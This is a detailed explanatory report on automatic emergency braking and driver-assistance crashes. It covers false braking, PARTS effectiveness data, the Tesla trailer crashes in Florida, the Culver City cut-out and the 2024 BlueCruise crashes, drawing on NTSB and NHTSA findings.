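To prevent the crash at 108 km/h, the system has to brake at least 0.8 seconds before the driver's last chance to steer around the van. During that interval, even a system with perfect sensors can brake unnecessarily, because the driver may be about to change lanes. Avoiding this would require information about the driver's intentions as well as the van's position.

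The sensors also perform worst when the system must decide early. On the 500-metre curve from the previous section, the software still predicts a straight path. At 108 km/h the system must decide 50 metres ahead, where the prediction is off by 2.5 metres, enough to put a signpost on the outside of the bend into the lane. At 50 km/h it can wait until 11 metres, where the error is about 12 centimetres.

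In both formulas, v is the closing speed. A car travelling at 108 km/h behind a truck doing 79 km/h closes at only 8 metres per second, and can wait until 0.44 seconds before impact to brake. Emergency braking can therefore start late for moving traffic, even on a motorway. A stopped vehicle there requires the earliest decision, based on a radar echo that looks like clutter. A designer who did not trust the sensors that far ahead would choose the 50 mph cut-off for stationary cars that Sam Abuelsamid described.

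A miss also does more harm at high speed, so under the decision rule the car should brake more readily. Designers who switch the function off above a certain speed are judging that detections become less reliable faster than the harm from a miss grows. That judgement may have been right for the radars of 2010, but it depends on the sensors and can't be derived from the formulas alone.

### Cars that braked for nothing

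Public evidence on false braking consists mostly of complaints, which do not give a rate per mile. Some drivers never file one, and others report braking that was justified by something they had not seen. The Buick trial recorded every alert, but those were only warnings. A car that braked fully with the same error rate would have been unsellable.

Carrier Management reported that by 2019 more than 80 drivers of recent Nissan Rogues had complained to regulators about unintended emergency braking. Ten of them said the road ahead had been clear. The other complaints are harder to interpret, since a driver can call braking false when the car reacted to a real object that posed no threat. Mazda also recalled its Mazda3 in 2019 because of sudden, unexpected emergency braking. With this and several similar recalls in mind, Consumer Reports (2023) urged NHTSA to test for false activation.

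Heavy trucks have the problem too. NHTSA opened an inquiry into certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane. The inquiry was still active in November 2026, according to Land Line, a magazine for truckers. Eighteen complaints are few for a large manufacturer, but a truck stopped in a travel lane can cause the kind of crash that emergency braking is meant to prevent.

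The triggers people report for false braking match the sensors' weaknesses. Truckers told regulators about shadows under an overpass and about guardrails on curves, where the rail is straight ahead of the truck. In Consumer Reports' evaluations, the poorer systems tended to be those that rely on cameras alone, which brake for overpass shadows and in rain and glare. Radar handles rain and changing light better but can mistake bridges and metal plates for obstacles, so removing either sensor replaces one set of false alarms with another. FMVSS 127 includes two false-activation tests, one of them with a steel plate on the road.

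### What emergency braking prevents

Even though it brakes late, AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes. The largest US studies come from PARTS. PARTS (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states.

Some cars are driven more than others, so PARTS compared how often vehicles with and without AEB struck the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles struck them from behind. The second number depends mainly on how much a car is driven in traffic, and should depend little on the car's own AEB. Vehicles with AEB struck the vehicle ahead 115,248 times and were struck from behind 364,432 times, a ratio of 0.32. For vehicles without it, the numbers were 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 0.42, a reduction of 58 percent. But newer cars differ from older ones in other ways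 too, and so do their drivers. After adjusting for these differences, PARTS put the reduction at 49 percent, plus or minus one point.

The mileage study checked this result using odometer readings from small SUVs and pickups, and found a reduction of 50 percent per mile driven, with a range of 47 to 53 percent.

The PARTS study also found that vehicles with AEB were hit from behind about 6 percent less often per mile, whereas frequent braking for no reason on busy roads should have made such crashes more common. A stricter version of the calculation was also consistent with no change or a small increase. Even so, rear-end crashes caused by phantom braking can't be common enough to show up in the totals, at least for those models. The stronger argument for caution is that false alarms annoy drivers and reduce their trust in the system.

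PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), published in November 2025, is the latest estimate and breaks the result down by severity:

| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5 to 49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8 to 56.8% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2 to 46.9% |

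Newer systems do somewhat better. The reduction for all crashes rose from 45.5 percent in model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 percent in 2021 to 2023 (the same report's summary gives 44 and 53). Pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with people outside vehicles, such as pedestrians and cyclists, by only 8.5 percent.

PARTS data show whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether the driver had it switched on. The 49 percent average therefore already reflects any benefit lost because annoyed drivers turned AEB off. The partnership is not neutral. The government pays for it, but NHTSA's *PARTS* explains that carmakers supply the data and that every decision needs a consensus among the members. However, an independent organization does the analysis, and the agreement between the two methods makes a large error unlikely.

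The 49 percent figure is a weak guide to the crashes in this report. PARTS studied vehicles from nine carmakers, not including Tesla. Police reports rarely record the speed before impact, and the study does not separate vehicles that had been standing still from those that had just braked. A system could prevent nearly every low-speed collision in queued traffic, miss most stopped trucks at 110 km/h, and still reach 49 percent.

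### Trust and the speeds left uncovered

Carmakers justify late braking by saying that drivers would dislike the alternative. When NHTSA kept most of FMVSS 127 unchanged in November 2024, John Bozzella, who heads their US trade group, said that the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* quotes him as adding that it would make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. His members have an interest in making this argument because they would have to pay for better sensors. But the derivation supports part of the complaint. A car that must stop for a vehicle ahead from well above 58 km/h will sometimes brake while its driver still has time to steer, and some drivers will hate that. Drivers in the Buick trial already distrusted a system that only sounded false warnings.

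Consumer groups and insurers reply that cautious systems protect drivers mainly at low speeds, where they need it least. Consumer Reports told NHTSA in 2023 that the vast majority of deaths occur at higher speeds, so it considered the 2016 pledge insufficient. A year later, it wrote in *NHTSA Protects Consumer Safety, Leaves Strong Automatic Emergency Braking Rule Intact* that many systems "do not reliably perform at higher speeds". The American Public Health Association (APHA, 2024) signed a letter with safety groups and several large insurers that called AEB's effectiveness indisputable. Insurers have a financial interest too, because they would have to pay for the crashes that AEB prevents.

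The PARTS results partly support the critics. AEB reduces fatal and serious crashes less than minor ones, and PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may be part of the reason. The data included too few fatal crashes for a stable estimate of AEB's effect on them alone, so they can't be used to determine how many deaths AEB prevents.

PARTS found that AEB was less effective on roads with lower speed limits, which seems to contradict critics who say it fails at speed. But a speed limit is a poor stand-in for closing speed. Many rear-end crashes on motorways probably happen in dense traffic, where both vehicles are moving and the software has time to wait. AEB also did worse at intersections, which are mostly on slower roads. The rare car that meets a stationary vehicle at full speed would hardly affect the average. This happened to two Fords using the company's hands-free system,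 BlueCruise, in 2024, and neither the drivers nor the automation braked, according to Skores (2026), in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*.

Both camps dislike false alarms. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to require braking at motorway speeds and, in the same submission, to tolerate less false braking in its tests. With a given set of sensors, meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet. Carmakers can meet both only if sensors and software get better at telling a van from a sign at 50 metres or more, and the two camps disagree about how far that has already happened. The rise from 45.5 to 51.6 percent cannot settle the dispute, because carmakers may have improved detection, or they may have lowered the threshold for braking and accepted more false alarms. Crash data cannot distinguish between these explanations without a count of false brakings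 per mile.

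## Tractor-trailers crossing the road (2016 to 2019, and since)

Carmakers designed the emergency braking systems of 2016 for rear-end crashes, not for crashes into the side of a truck turning across a highway. Two drivers died in Florida when their Teslas, running on Autopilot, each hit the side of a trailer, one near Williston in May 2016 and the other in Delray Beach in March 2019. Neither car slowed or warned its driver before impact.

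The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate carmakers, reported on both crashes. NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened a defect inquiry after the first crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect.

### What the cars recorded

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a 2015 Model S was heading east on US-27A, a divided highway with junctions, when an oncoming truck turned left across the car's lanes. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) puts the car's speed at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The car hit the right side of the truck's refrigerated trailer, lost its roof as it passed underneath, and travelled another 910 feet. The day was clear and the road dry, and the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

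The car's log contains no sign that the software registered the truck as a moving vehicle or a stationary object. The cruise control had not detected a vehicle ahead for 95 seconds. Both the collision warning and AEB were on. Investigators recovered some camera images from the car's memory card, but none showed the crash.

The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a few minutes before civil twilight, on US 441 near a junction without street lighting. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a truck that left a farm driveway, slowed but did not fully stop at the stop sign, and crossed the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. A 2018 Model 3 hit the trailer just behind its middle. The driver had switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before it. For the last 7.7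 seconds, the car detected no force on the steering wheel. It gave no reminder to hold the wheel, because at that speed the first one would have come only after about 25 seconds.

This time the investigators learned more about what the sensors had done. Tesla told them that the camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck as an object or threat. No camera detection ever matched one from the radar, and AEB needed both.

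| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Clear afternoon | Dark, just before twilight |
| Car | 2015 Model S | 2018 Model 3 |
| Car's speed (limit) | 74 mph (65) | 69 mph (55) |
| Truck | Turning left across the lanes | Crossing at about 11 mph |
| Camera | No detection on record | Inconsistent detection and tracking |
| Radar | No detection on record | Never matched the camera |
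| Warning | None | None |
| Automatic braking | None | None |

Much of this evidence came through Tesla. After Williston, the NTSB had to rely on the company and its proprietary software to read the car's data. Tesla also provided the account of the mismatch between camera and radar at Delray Beach, although video from the car and from a security camera confirms that the truck was in view.

In both crashes the car passed beneath the trailer, which engineers call underride. The trailer's lower edge is higher than the car's bonnet, so it misses the crumple zone and strikes the windscreen pillars and roof. Side guards can help, but testers typically evaluate them at 35 mph, and the NTSB thought they were unlikely to have changed the outcome at 74 mph.

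### Why the side of a trailer is hard to recognize

The Williston car used a camera chip from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier. According to NHTSA (2017), which closed the defect inquiry, the chip classified vehicles using a large set of images of their rears. The side of a trailer would not have counted as a true target in that set. It lay outside the training distribution, and a bigger or closer trailer would have been no easier to classify.

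Tesla blamed poor contrast. Its blog post, which Electrek quoted, said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky". The heights of the trailer and camera make this plausible. The lower edge of the Delray Beach trailer was 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road. If a camera behind the windscreen sits at 1.3 metres, the edge of such a trailer appears just below the horizon, so almost the whole side appears where the sky would otherwise be. At Williston the sun was high and behind the car, and would have lit the side of the trailer that faced the camera.

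But no image survives to confirm that explanation, and it does not fit the Delray Beach crash, where the sky was still dark and the trailer had red-and-white reflective tape along its lower edge. Darkness makes detection harder in other ways, but one failure happened on a bright afternoon and another before dawn, which suggests that the trailer's shape was at least as much of a problem as the light.

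The gap under the trailer may have contributed too. Tesla said that since January 2016 Autopilot had braked for any interruption of the "ground plane", the road surface as the camera sees it, if the radar data matched. Between the tractor's wheels and the trailer's rear wheels, the road surface continues under the trailer, so software checking for interruptions would find little missing there. This is an inference from the geometry, and neither Tesla nor the investigators reported it.

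The radar had a different problem, because it measures only motion along its line of sight. Four seconds before the Delray Beach impact, the front of the truck was roughly 7 metres to the side of the car's path and the car was 123 metres away. The truck was moving at 4.9 metres per second, but only about 0.3 metres per second of that was towards the car. In the radar data, the truck would have looked stationary, like a sign or a bridge.

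Electrek's *Tesla elaborates on Autopilot’s automatic emergency braking capacity over Mobileye’s system* reprinted Tesla's statement that the trailer's radar signature "would have looked very similar to an overhead sign". The wording suggests that Tesla was inferring what the echo looked like, and the NTSB's report includes no recording of one. Tesla's explanation still fits the limits of a radar that can't measure height, because a trailer and a sign gantry are both large metal surfaces above the road with open space underneath.

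A related explanation, that the radar beam passed under the trailer, is weaker. If the 4-degree beam from the earlier bridge example were mounted half a metre above the road, its upper edge would be higher than 1.1 metres at any distance beyond about 17 metres. Part of the beam would therefore hit the trailer's side until roughly the last half second. The echo could still have been weak, because the lower part of the beam would pass underneath and a flat side that is not square to the car reflects much of the rest away.

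### How much time the software had

Crossing traffic is also hard to predict. A human driver who sees a truck edging out of a driveway can slow down just in case, but AEB has to wait until the paths are almost certain to meet. The 2011 research that NHTSA cited found that systems usually recognized a crossing target "very late or not at all prior to impact".

The problem is smaller for a long, slow truck, though. The Delray Beach truck was 68.4 feet long. At a steady 11 mph, its front would have reached the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was 80 metres away. At the full braking assumed in the previous section, 9 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 69 mph needs 53 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 1.7 seconds before it would hit the truck. A system that reacted only once the truck was in the lane would have had almost a second to start braking.

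By then it would only have needed to recognize that something large was across the lane, not predict the truck's movement. That is the same task as recognizing a stopped van from the side. I think the usual label, "crossing path collision", makes these two crashes sound more unusual than they were.

### What Mobileye, Tesla and NHTSA said braking was for

When news of the Williston crash broke, Mobileye said that emergency braking at the time was designed only to avoid rear-end collisions. Its communications chief, Dan Galves, told reporters that current systems "are not designed to actuate upon" a vehicle crossing from the side. Mobileye planned to add detection of vehicles turning across the car's path from 2018.

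Tesla replied that it had designed Autopilot in-house from dozens of components, some from outside suppliers, and that the system braked for any obstruction in the road that both sensors confirmed. In this case, it said, the trailer's white side and its sign-like radar echo "caused automatic braking not to fire".

eWeek's *Tesla, Mobileye End Partnership Following Fatal Crash* set the two explanations side by side, and they differ on more than detail. If Mobileye was right, nobody had designed the car to brake for the trailer. If Tesla was right, the trailer was the kind of object the car should have braked for, and perception failed.

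Both companies had reasons to prefer their own version. They announced their split that July, and Tesla said that Mobileye could not keep up with its product changes. Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, was worried about his company's reputation. Fortune (2016) reported him saying that Mobileye had been uneasy about Tesla boasting of Autopilot while telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

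NHTSA accepted the narrower description, concluding that Tesla had designed the system to avoid or soften rear-end collisions and that braking for crossing traffic was outside its expected capabilities. But NHTSA added in a footnote to the same document that, with cruise control on, the system was also designed to detect and avoid stationary objects in the car's path. The NTSB also described this function, which could respond to an object that the camera had detected but could not classify, as long as the radar had detected it too. The Williston car therefore had a second way to trigger braking that did not depend on recognizing the back of a vehicle.

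By the time of the Delray Beach investigation, Tesla itself was using the narrow description, telling the NTSB that its collision warning and AEB were not designed to activate for crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. That is hard to reconcile with its 2016 statement, which suggested that the car would have braked for a darker trailer.

### Can a failure outside the design scope be a defect?

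NHTSA closed the inquiry because it could not identify a defect in the Williston car, meaning a failure to perform as designed or an unreasonable risk. It argued, roughly, that no carmaker had designed AEB for crossing traffic, that the technology could not yet handle it reliably, and that Tesla had told drivers to pay attention.

Good evidence supports the technical part. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none said that its AEB systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. The 2011 project, run jointly by carmakers and sponsored by NHTSA, had built tests for straight crossing paths and for left turns across traffic. No system responded reliably at any setting. According to the project's report, making systems react in these situations could also increase false braking. After the Williston crash, NHTSA tested a 2015 Model S and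 a 2015 Mercedes C300 with a realistic artificial vehicle, and neither car responded effectively in the straight-crossing or left-turn scenario. Both avoided most of the rear-end crashes in the same test series.

I find this a convincing defence of emergency braking. A Model S without Autopilot, or a Mercedes, would have had much the same limitation.

It is less convincing as a defence of Autopilot. Drivers who steer and control the speed themselves have to look at the road, but with Autopilot on they can look away for a long time without the car leaving its lane. NHTSA acknowledged that, under a 1975 court decision against General Motors, a risk from ordinary, foreseeable misuse can count as a defect. The agency called a distraction of more than seven seconds, like the one at Williston, "uncommon, but foreseeable". It accepted that Tesla's warnings and hands-on-wheel check dealt with the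 risk, but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

The NTSB agreed that the system was not designed to identify the crossing truck, but concluded that if a system cannot detect crossing traffic, the carmaker should not let drivers use it where traffic crosses. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, which traffic can join only by ramps. The cars still let drivers switch on Autopilot on US-27A and US 441, although neither was a limited-access road. US 441 had 34 side roads and driveways in the five miles around the Delray Beach crash.

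Restricting the system by road type would not have required new technology, because the 2015 car already used map data to classify roads. It limited the Williston driver to 5 mph above the speed limit on an undivided road earlier in the trip, but would have allowed 90 mph on US-27A, which its software classed as a "preferred" road. A driver might reasonably have taken the higher limit as a sign that the system could handle the road.

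The hands-on-wheel check did not make up for this. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, it detected the Williston driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The check relied on steering force, which the NTSB called a poor substitute for knowing where a driver is looking. The NTSB asked six carmakers to limit their systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Five replied to its satisfaction, and Tesla did not formally reply.

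Tesla did answer the argument during another investigation, into a 2018 crash in California. It said that limits on where a system may operate do not apply at Level 2, because the driver decides which environments are acceptable. It also said that drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive. NHTSA told the NTSB that it had no plans to check whether carmakers enforced such limits, but would act if it found a defect trend.

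Tesla's position is consistent with the definition of Level 2, but it assumes an attentive driver. The NTSB bases its case on evidence that people are bad at monitoring automation that usually works. In its Delray Beach report, the board put the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention first, as it had at Williston. It listed Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to verify such restrictions as contributing to the crash.

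Another weakness of the design-scope argument is that carmakers set the scope themselves. A company that promised less would have fewer defects by this standard, even if its cars crashed just as often. The argument can show that a car met its specification, but not whether the specification was good enough for the roads where people used the car. NHTSA wrote much less about that second question in its document.

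### Crossing traffic on the test track

Six years after Williston, the US motoring club AAA ran similar tests on newer cars. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022) covers a straight crossing and a left turn in front of an oncoming car. According to AAA's *Braking Bad*, the club used four popular 2022 models: a Chevrolet Equinox, a Ford Explorer, a Honda CR-V and a Toyota RAV4.

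| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead, 30 mph | 17 of 20 runs without a collision |
| Stationary car ahead, 40 mph | Every model hit the target at least once, two of them in all five runs |
| Car crossing at 90 degrees, 30 mph | No collision avoided |
| Left turn in front of an oncoming car, 10 mph | No collision avoided |

In the crossing and turning tests, none of the cars sounded an alert or braked before the impact, according to MotorBiscuit's *AAA Tests Reveal Limitations of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology*. AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022) attributes 39.2 percent of deaths in a large group of two-car crashes between 2016 and 2020 to these two types of crash. The group excludes crashes with trucks and those in which the striking car had skidded or left the road.

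However, the results are a poor guide to how systems handle crossing trailers. If two cars approach a junction at right angles, both at 30 mph, each stays 45 degrees to the side of the other until they meet, so a camera with a narrow forward view may never capture the other car. In the Delray Beach crash, the part of the trailer that the Model 3 hit was only about 9 degrees to the side as the car approached, because the truck was moving much more slowly than the car. That was well within a forward camera's view, but the software still failed to track it. A system with wider-view cameras could therefore pass AAA's crossing test and still not recognize a trailer.

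Euro NCAP, the European consumer testing programme, has gone further than US regulators. In 2020 it began testing cars as they turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle, as Mobileye had said it would. It added vehicles crossing at right angles in 2023, and its 2026 protocols keep both kinds of test. The ratings give carmakers a commercial reason to extend AEB to junctions. The other vehicle in these tests is a soft dummy shaped like a small passenger car, so a good score is not evidence that the car would brake for the side of a trailer.

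NTSB (2023) made a similar complaint about the proposed US rule, NHTSA's FMVSS 127, pointing out that all the vehicle tests used the profile of a compact car in the same lane. The NTSB had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to add the profiles of crossing vehicles, roadside hardware and other common obstacles to its consumer tests. The final standard still tests AEB only against a vehicle ahead in the lane and pedestrians.

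### Newer sensors, same kind of crash

Tesla's equipment changed between the two Florida crashes. The company had stopped working with Mobileye, and the 2018 Model 3 had eight cameras, three of them facing forward. The car still combined camera and radar data, and AEB still acted only when the two agreed. The additional cameras did not help when the software could not keep track of what they showed.

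Tesla later removed the radar as well. In July 2023, a Model Y went under a tractor-trailer that was pulling out of a truck stop in Fauquier County, Virginia, and the driver died. The county sheriff's office later said Autopilot had been on. If the car was built without radar, conflicting camera and radar readings cannot have caused the crash. Without radar, a sign-like echo can no longer override a correct camera detection, but the camera is the only sensor that can find the trailer.

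## Stopped vehicles revealed when the car ahead swerves (2018 onward)

A trailer crossing the road is usually in view for several seconds, but in a cut-out, a stopped vehicle stays hidden behind the car in front until that car swerves around it. On 22 January 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot in Culver City, California, hit a stopped fire engine after the car ahead swerved around it. Nobody was hurt, and the Tesla's data survived.

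### Culver City, second by second

Firefighters attending a crash on the other side of Interstate 405 had parked their engine diagonally across the southbound carpool lane, with its emergency lights on. At 8:40 a.m. a 2014 Model S came down that lane in heavy traffic. NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs its last 15 seconds:

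| Time before impact | Vehicle ahead | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | A car, 9 to 14 m ahead | Speeds up from 9 to 18 mph |
| 7 to 4 s | A large SUV or pickup, gap shrinking from 45 to 33 m | Holds 21 mph |
| 4 to 3 s | The SUV or pickup moves into the next lane | Loses the vehicle it was following |
| 3 to 0 s | None | Speeds up from 21 to 31 mph |
| 0.49 s | Stationary object detected | Sounds the collision warning |
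| 0 s | Fire engine | Hits it at 30.9 mph |

The first press reports gave a much higher speed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018) took its figure of 65 mph from a tweet by the firefighters' union. The driver later told investigators that he had set the cruise control to 65 mph, although the data show it was set to 80. Most systems of the time were designed to ignore stopped vehicles at motorway speeds such as 65 mph, but the car was travelling at 21 mph, slowly enough for emergency braking to be useful.

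The car covered about 35 metres in the last three seconds. Gentle braking, at 1.3 metres per second squared, would have stopped it within that distance from 21 mph. Instead it accelerated at about 1.5 metres per second squared, and the extra speed more than doubled the energy of the impact. By the time the system detected the fire engine, less than 7 metres remained. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 13 metres per second squared, more than the tyres could deliver.

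AEB needed the radar and the camera to agree, as it did at Delray Beach, and it never activated. Tesla told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent the system from classifying a vehicle as a threat. A fire engine stopped at an angle may well be such a shape, but the NTSB had no camera data, so it is unclear which sensor kept AEB from braking.

The owner's manual warned that the cruise control "may not brake/decelerate for stationary vehicles", especially above 50 mph when "a vehicle you are following moves out of your driving path". The driver had not read the manual. According to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019), he particularly liked using Autopilot in carpool lanes because the traffic ahead doesn't usually change lanes there.

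He told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, and a witness thought he was looking down at a phone. The car had not detected his hands on the wheel for 3 minutes 41 seconds. Below 25 mph, the software allowed ten minutes before reminding him. The NTSB attributed the crash to his inattention and overreliance on the system, his use of it against Tesla's guidance, and a design that let him stop paying attention. In response, Tesla told Fortune (2019) that drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". Even if true on average, that is little evidence of how the car handles a cut-out.

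### The time a cut-out leaves

Culver City was a slow crash, and the car had enough room to stop. At motorway speed there is much less to spare.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), 60 metres behind another vehicle. The vehicle ahead swerves 45 metres short of a stopped one. Ignoring the lengths of the vehicles, the stopped one is 105 metres away when it comes into view, so the time to collision, T, is 3.5 seconds. If the car brakes after a delay of t seconds, the remaining distance is v × (T − t), and the deceleration needed to stop within it is:

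a = v / (2 × (T − t))

After 1 second, 75 metres remain and the car must brake at 6 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is hard braking but possible. After 2 seconds, 45 metres remain and it must brake at 10 metres per second squared, which is more than the grip of most tyres allows. With the full braking assumed earlier, 9 metres per second squared, it would still hit the stopped vehicle at about 34 km/h.

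The same formula gives the results for other cut-outs at this speed:

| Time to collision when revealed | Needed after 1 s | Needed after 2 s | Longest delay with full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 15 m/s² | Already hit | 0.3 s |
| 2.5 s | 10 m/s² | 30 m/s² | 0.8 s |
| 3 s | 7.5 m/s² | 15 m/s² | 1.3 s |
| 3.5 s | 6 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 1.8 s |
| 4.3 s | 4.5 m/s² | 6.5 m/s² | 2.6 s |

Following distance has a large effect. If the car in the example follows at 30 metres instead of 60, it loses one second and drops from the 3.5-second row to the 2.5-second row. A driver who chooses the shortest gap setting on the cruise control loses that second, and the dashboard doesn't show the loss.

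Cruise control cannot prevent the collision by itself in the 3.5-second case. Even if the car began braking at the ISO limit of 3.5 metres per second squared the moment the stopped vehicle appeared, it would need 4.3 seconds, and would hit the vehicle at about 46 km/h. Only emergency braking is strong enough, but its designers made it require more evidence before it activates.

### Why the car speeds up

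Before a cut-out, the cruise control follows the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle leaves the lane, the tracker drops it as a target. The software in effect treats a lane without a tracked vehicle as clear, so the cruise control returns to the speed the driver set.

The stopped vehicle does not become the new target, because the radar has never detected it moving and the software discards its echo along with those of signs and bridges. The camera could correct this, but the vehicle ahead was blocking its view too. The object detector has to find the stopped vehicle in the first few images after the vehicle ahead swerves, and some of those may show only part of it.

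In the motorway example, suppose the set speed is higher than the car's current speed, and the car accelerates at 1 metre per second squared for the 2 seconds before it brakes. The deceleration it needs rises from 10 to nearly 12 metres per second squared.

A driver who sees the car ahead swerve will usually lift off the accelerator before knowing why. Software could do something similar by holding the car's speed for a few seconds after losing the vehicle it was following. In Culver City, that would have given the Tesla about 3.7 seconds before impact instead of 3, and even without braking it would have hit the fire engine at 21 mph instead of 31. But the car would also respond sluggishly every time a slower vehicle moved aside, which happens on nearly every motorway trip.

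Two months later, a Model X on Autopilot also sped up before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The car itself steered left, out of the path of the car it had been following and towards a concrete lane divider. It accelerated from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds, Ars Technica reported from the NTSB's early findings. That May, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire truck near Salt Lake City at 60 mph.

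### Stopped targets on the test track

In August 2018, IIHS published tests of five cars with Level 2 systems. Engineers drove them on a track at 31 mph towards a stationary inflatable car, first with only AEB active, then with adaptive cruise control on. In a separate cut-out test, the vehicle ahead changed lanes about 4.3 seconds before the test car would have reached the target.

| Car | Stationary target, AEB only | Stationary target, cruise control on | Cut-out at 4.3 s |
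|---|---|---|---|
| BMW 5 Series (2017) | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Mercedes-Benz E-Class (2017) | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |
| Tesla Model S (2016) | Hit | Avoided | Avoided |
| Tesla Model 3 (2018) | Hit | Avoided | Avoided |
| Volvo S90 (2018) | Avoided | Avoided, with late, hard braking | Avoided |

All five passed the cut-out test, but 4.3 seconds is ample time to stop. Even at 30 metres per second, a car that took a full second to react would need only half of its braking capacity. The inflatable target also looks like the back of an ordinary car, which the camera software has learned to recognize from many examples.

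The same cars did worse on public roads. Every model except the Model 3 sometimes failed to respond to stopped vehicles. At about 55 mph, the E-Class briefly detected a pickup waiting at a traffic light, then lost it and kept going until the IIHS driver braked. The Model 3 instead slowed down unnecessarily 12 times in 180 miles, seven of them where trees cast shadows on the road. That is too little driving to rank the cars, but the results fit the trade-off between missed detections and false alarms.

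Euro NCAP and Thatcham Research, the British insurers' test centre, ran cut-out tests the same year on ten models, from the Toyota Corolla to the Tesla Model S. The NTSB noted that the tests were preliminary and not part of a validated protocol, and that several models performed inadequately when they encountered a stationary vehicle. The weakness was therefore common in the industry when the Culver City crash made news.

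Euro NCAP has since made cut-outs part of its assessment of driver assistance. Its October 2025 protocol reveals the hidden vehicle at times to collision of 3 and 2 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). At 30 metres per second, the 2-second version would leave the software a third of a second to decide, so even a well-designed car may only be able to reduce the impact speed.

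In July 2025 the Chinese car platform Dongchedi tested 36 cars on six hazards, including a cut-out, on a closed motorway. Two Teslas did best, handling five. None of the cars, most of them recent models with elaborate assistance systems, handled all six. That result is more useful than the ranking, which means little because so many vehicles were moving around the test car that the test was closer to a demonstration than a controlled experiment.

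### Darkness and flashing lights

Many of the stopped vehicles that Teslas hit were police cars and fire engines with their lights flashing, often at night. Although the lights are a strong warning to people, they can make the vehicle harder to recognize in camera images.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested why object detectors can miss cars with flashing emergency lights. The team filmed such cars in the dark, using 14 flashing patterns, and ran four widely used detectors on the recordings. A detector gives each box it draws around an object a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1, and the software ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Bright light scatters inside the lens and spreads over the image as flare, hiding edges and textures that the detector relies on. As the lights flashed, the car's score rose and fell, and at times it dropped below the threshold,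 so the car disappeared from the detector's output although it was still in the picture.

Tracking can make this worse. Suppose the lights flash twice a second and the detector loses the car for half of each cycle, so it sees the car for a quarter of a second at a time. A tracker that requires half a second of unbroken detections before accepting a new object would never accept the car. A tracker that tolerates gaps would accept it, but would also keep tracking more false objects.

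The team also tested seven commercial systems, most of them dashboard cameras with built-in warnings, along with a Tesla Model 3. Existing software for removing flare was too slow or too ineffective for driving. The team's fix raised the lowest confidence scores of two detectors by 0.33 on average, which suggests that better training and processing can remove much of the problem.

The experiments show that flashing lights can cause missed detections, but not that they caused any particular crash. Production cars combine many images, and sometimes radar data, in ways their makers do not publish. Flashing lights are also a poor explanation for the Culver City crash, which happened in the morning, when flare is weaker.

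In September 2021, a few weeks after NHTSA opened an inquiry into crashes at emergency scenes, Tesla sent its cars an update meant to make them recognize flashing emergency lights at night and slow down. Engineers can train a network to treat these lights as evidence of a stopped vehicle if the training data include enough such scenes.

Darkness makes detection harder even without flashing lights. The manual for Ford's Mustang Mach-E, an electric SUV, warns that detection of vehicles without tail lights is limited at night. In two crashes in early 2024, this weakness combined with high speed.

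### Two Fords at night

Both cars were 2022 Mach-Es driving hands-free with BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, and both had radar as well as a camera. In San Antonio, on 24 February 2024, one was travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 when it hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, the other hit a Hyundai Elantra at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius, apparently to help, and the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

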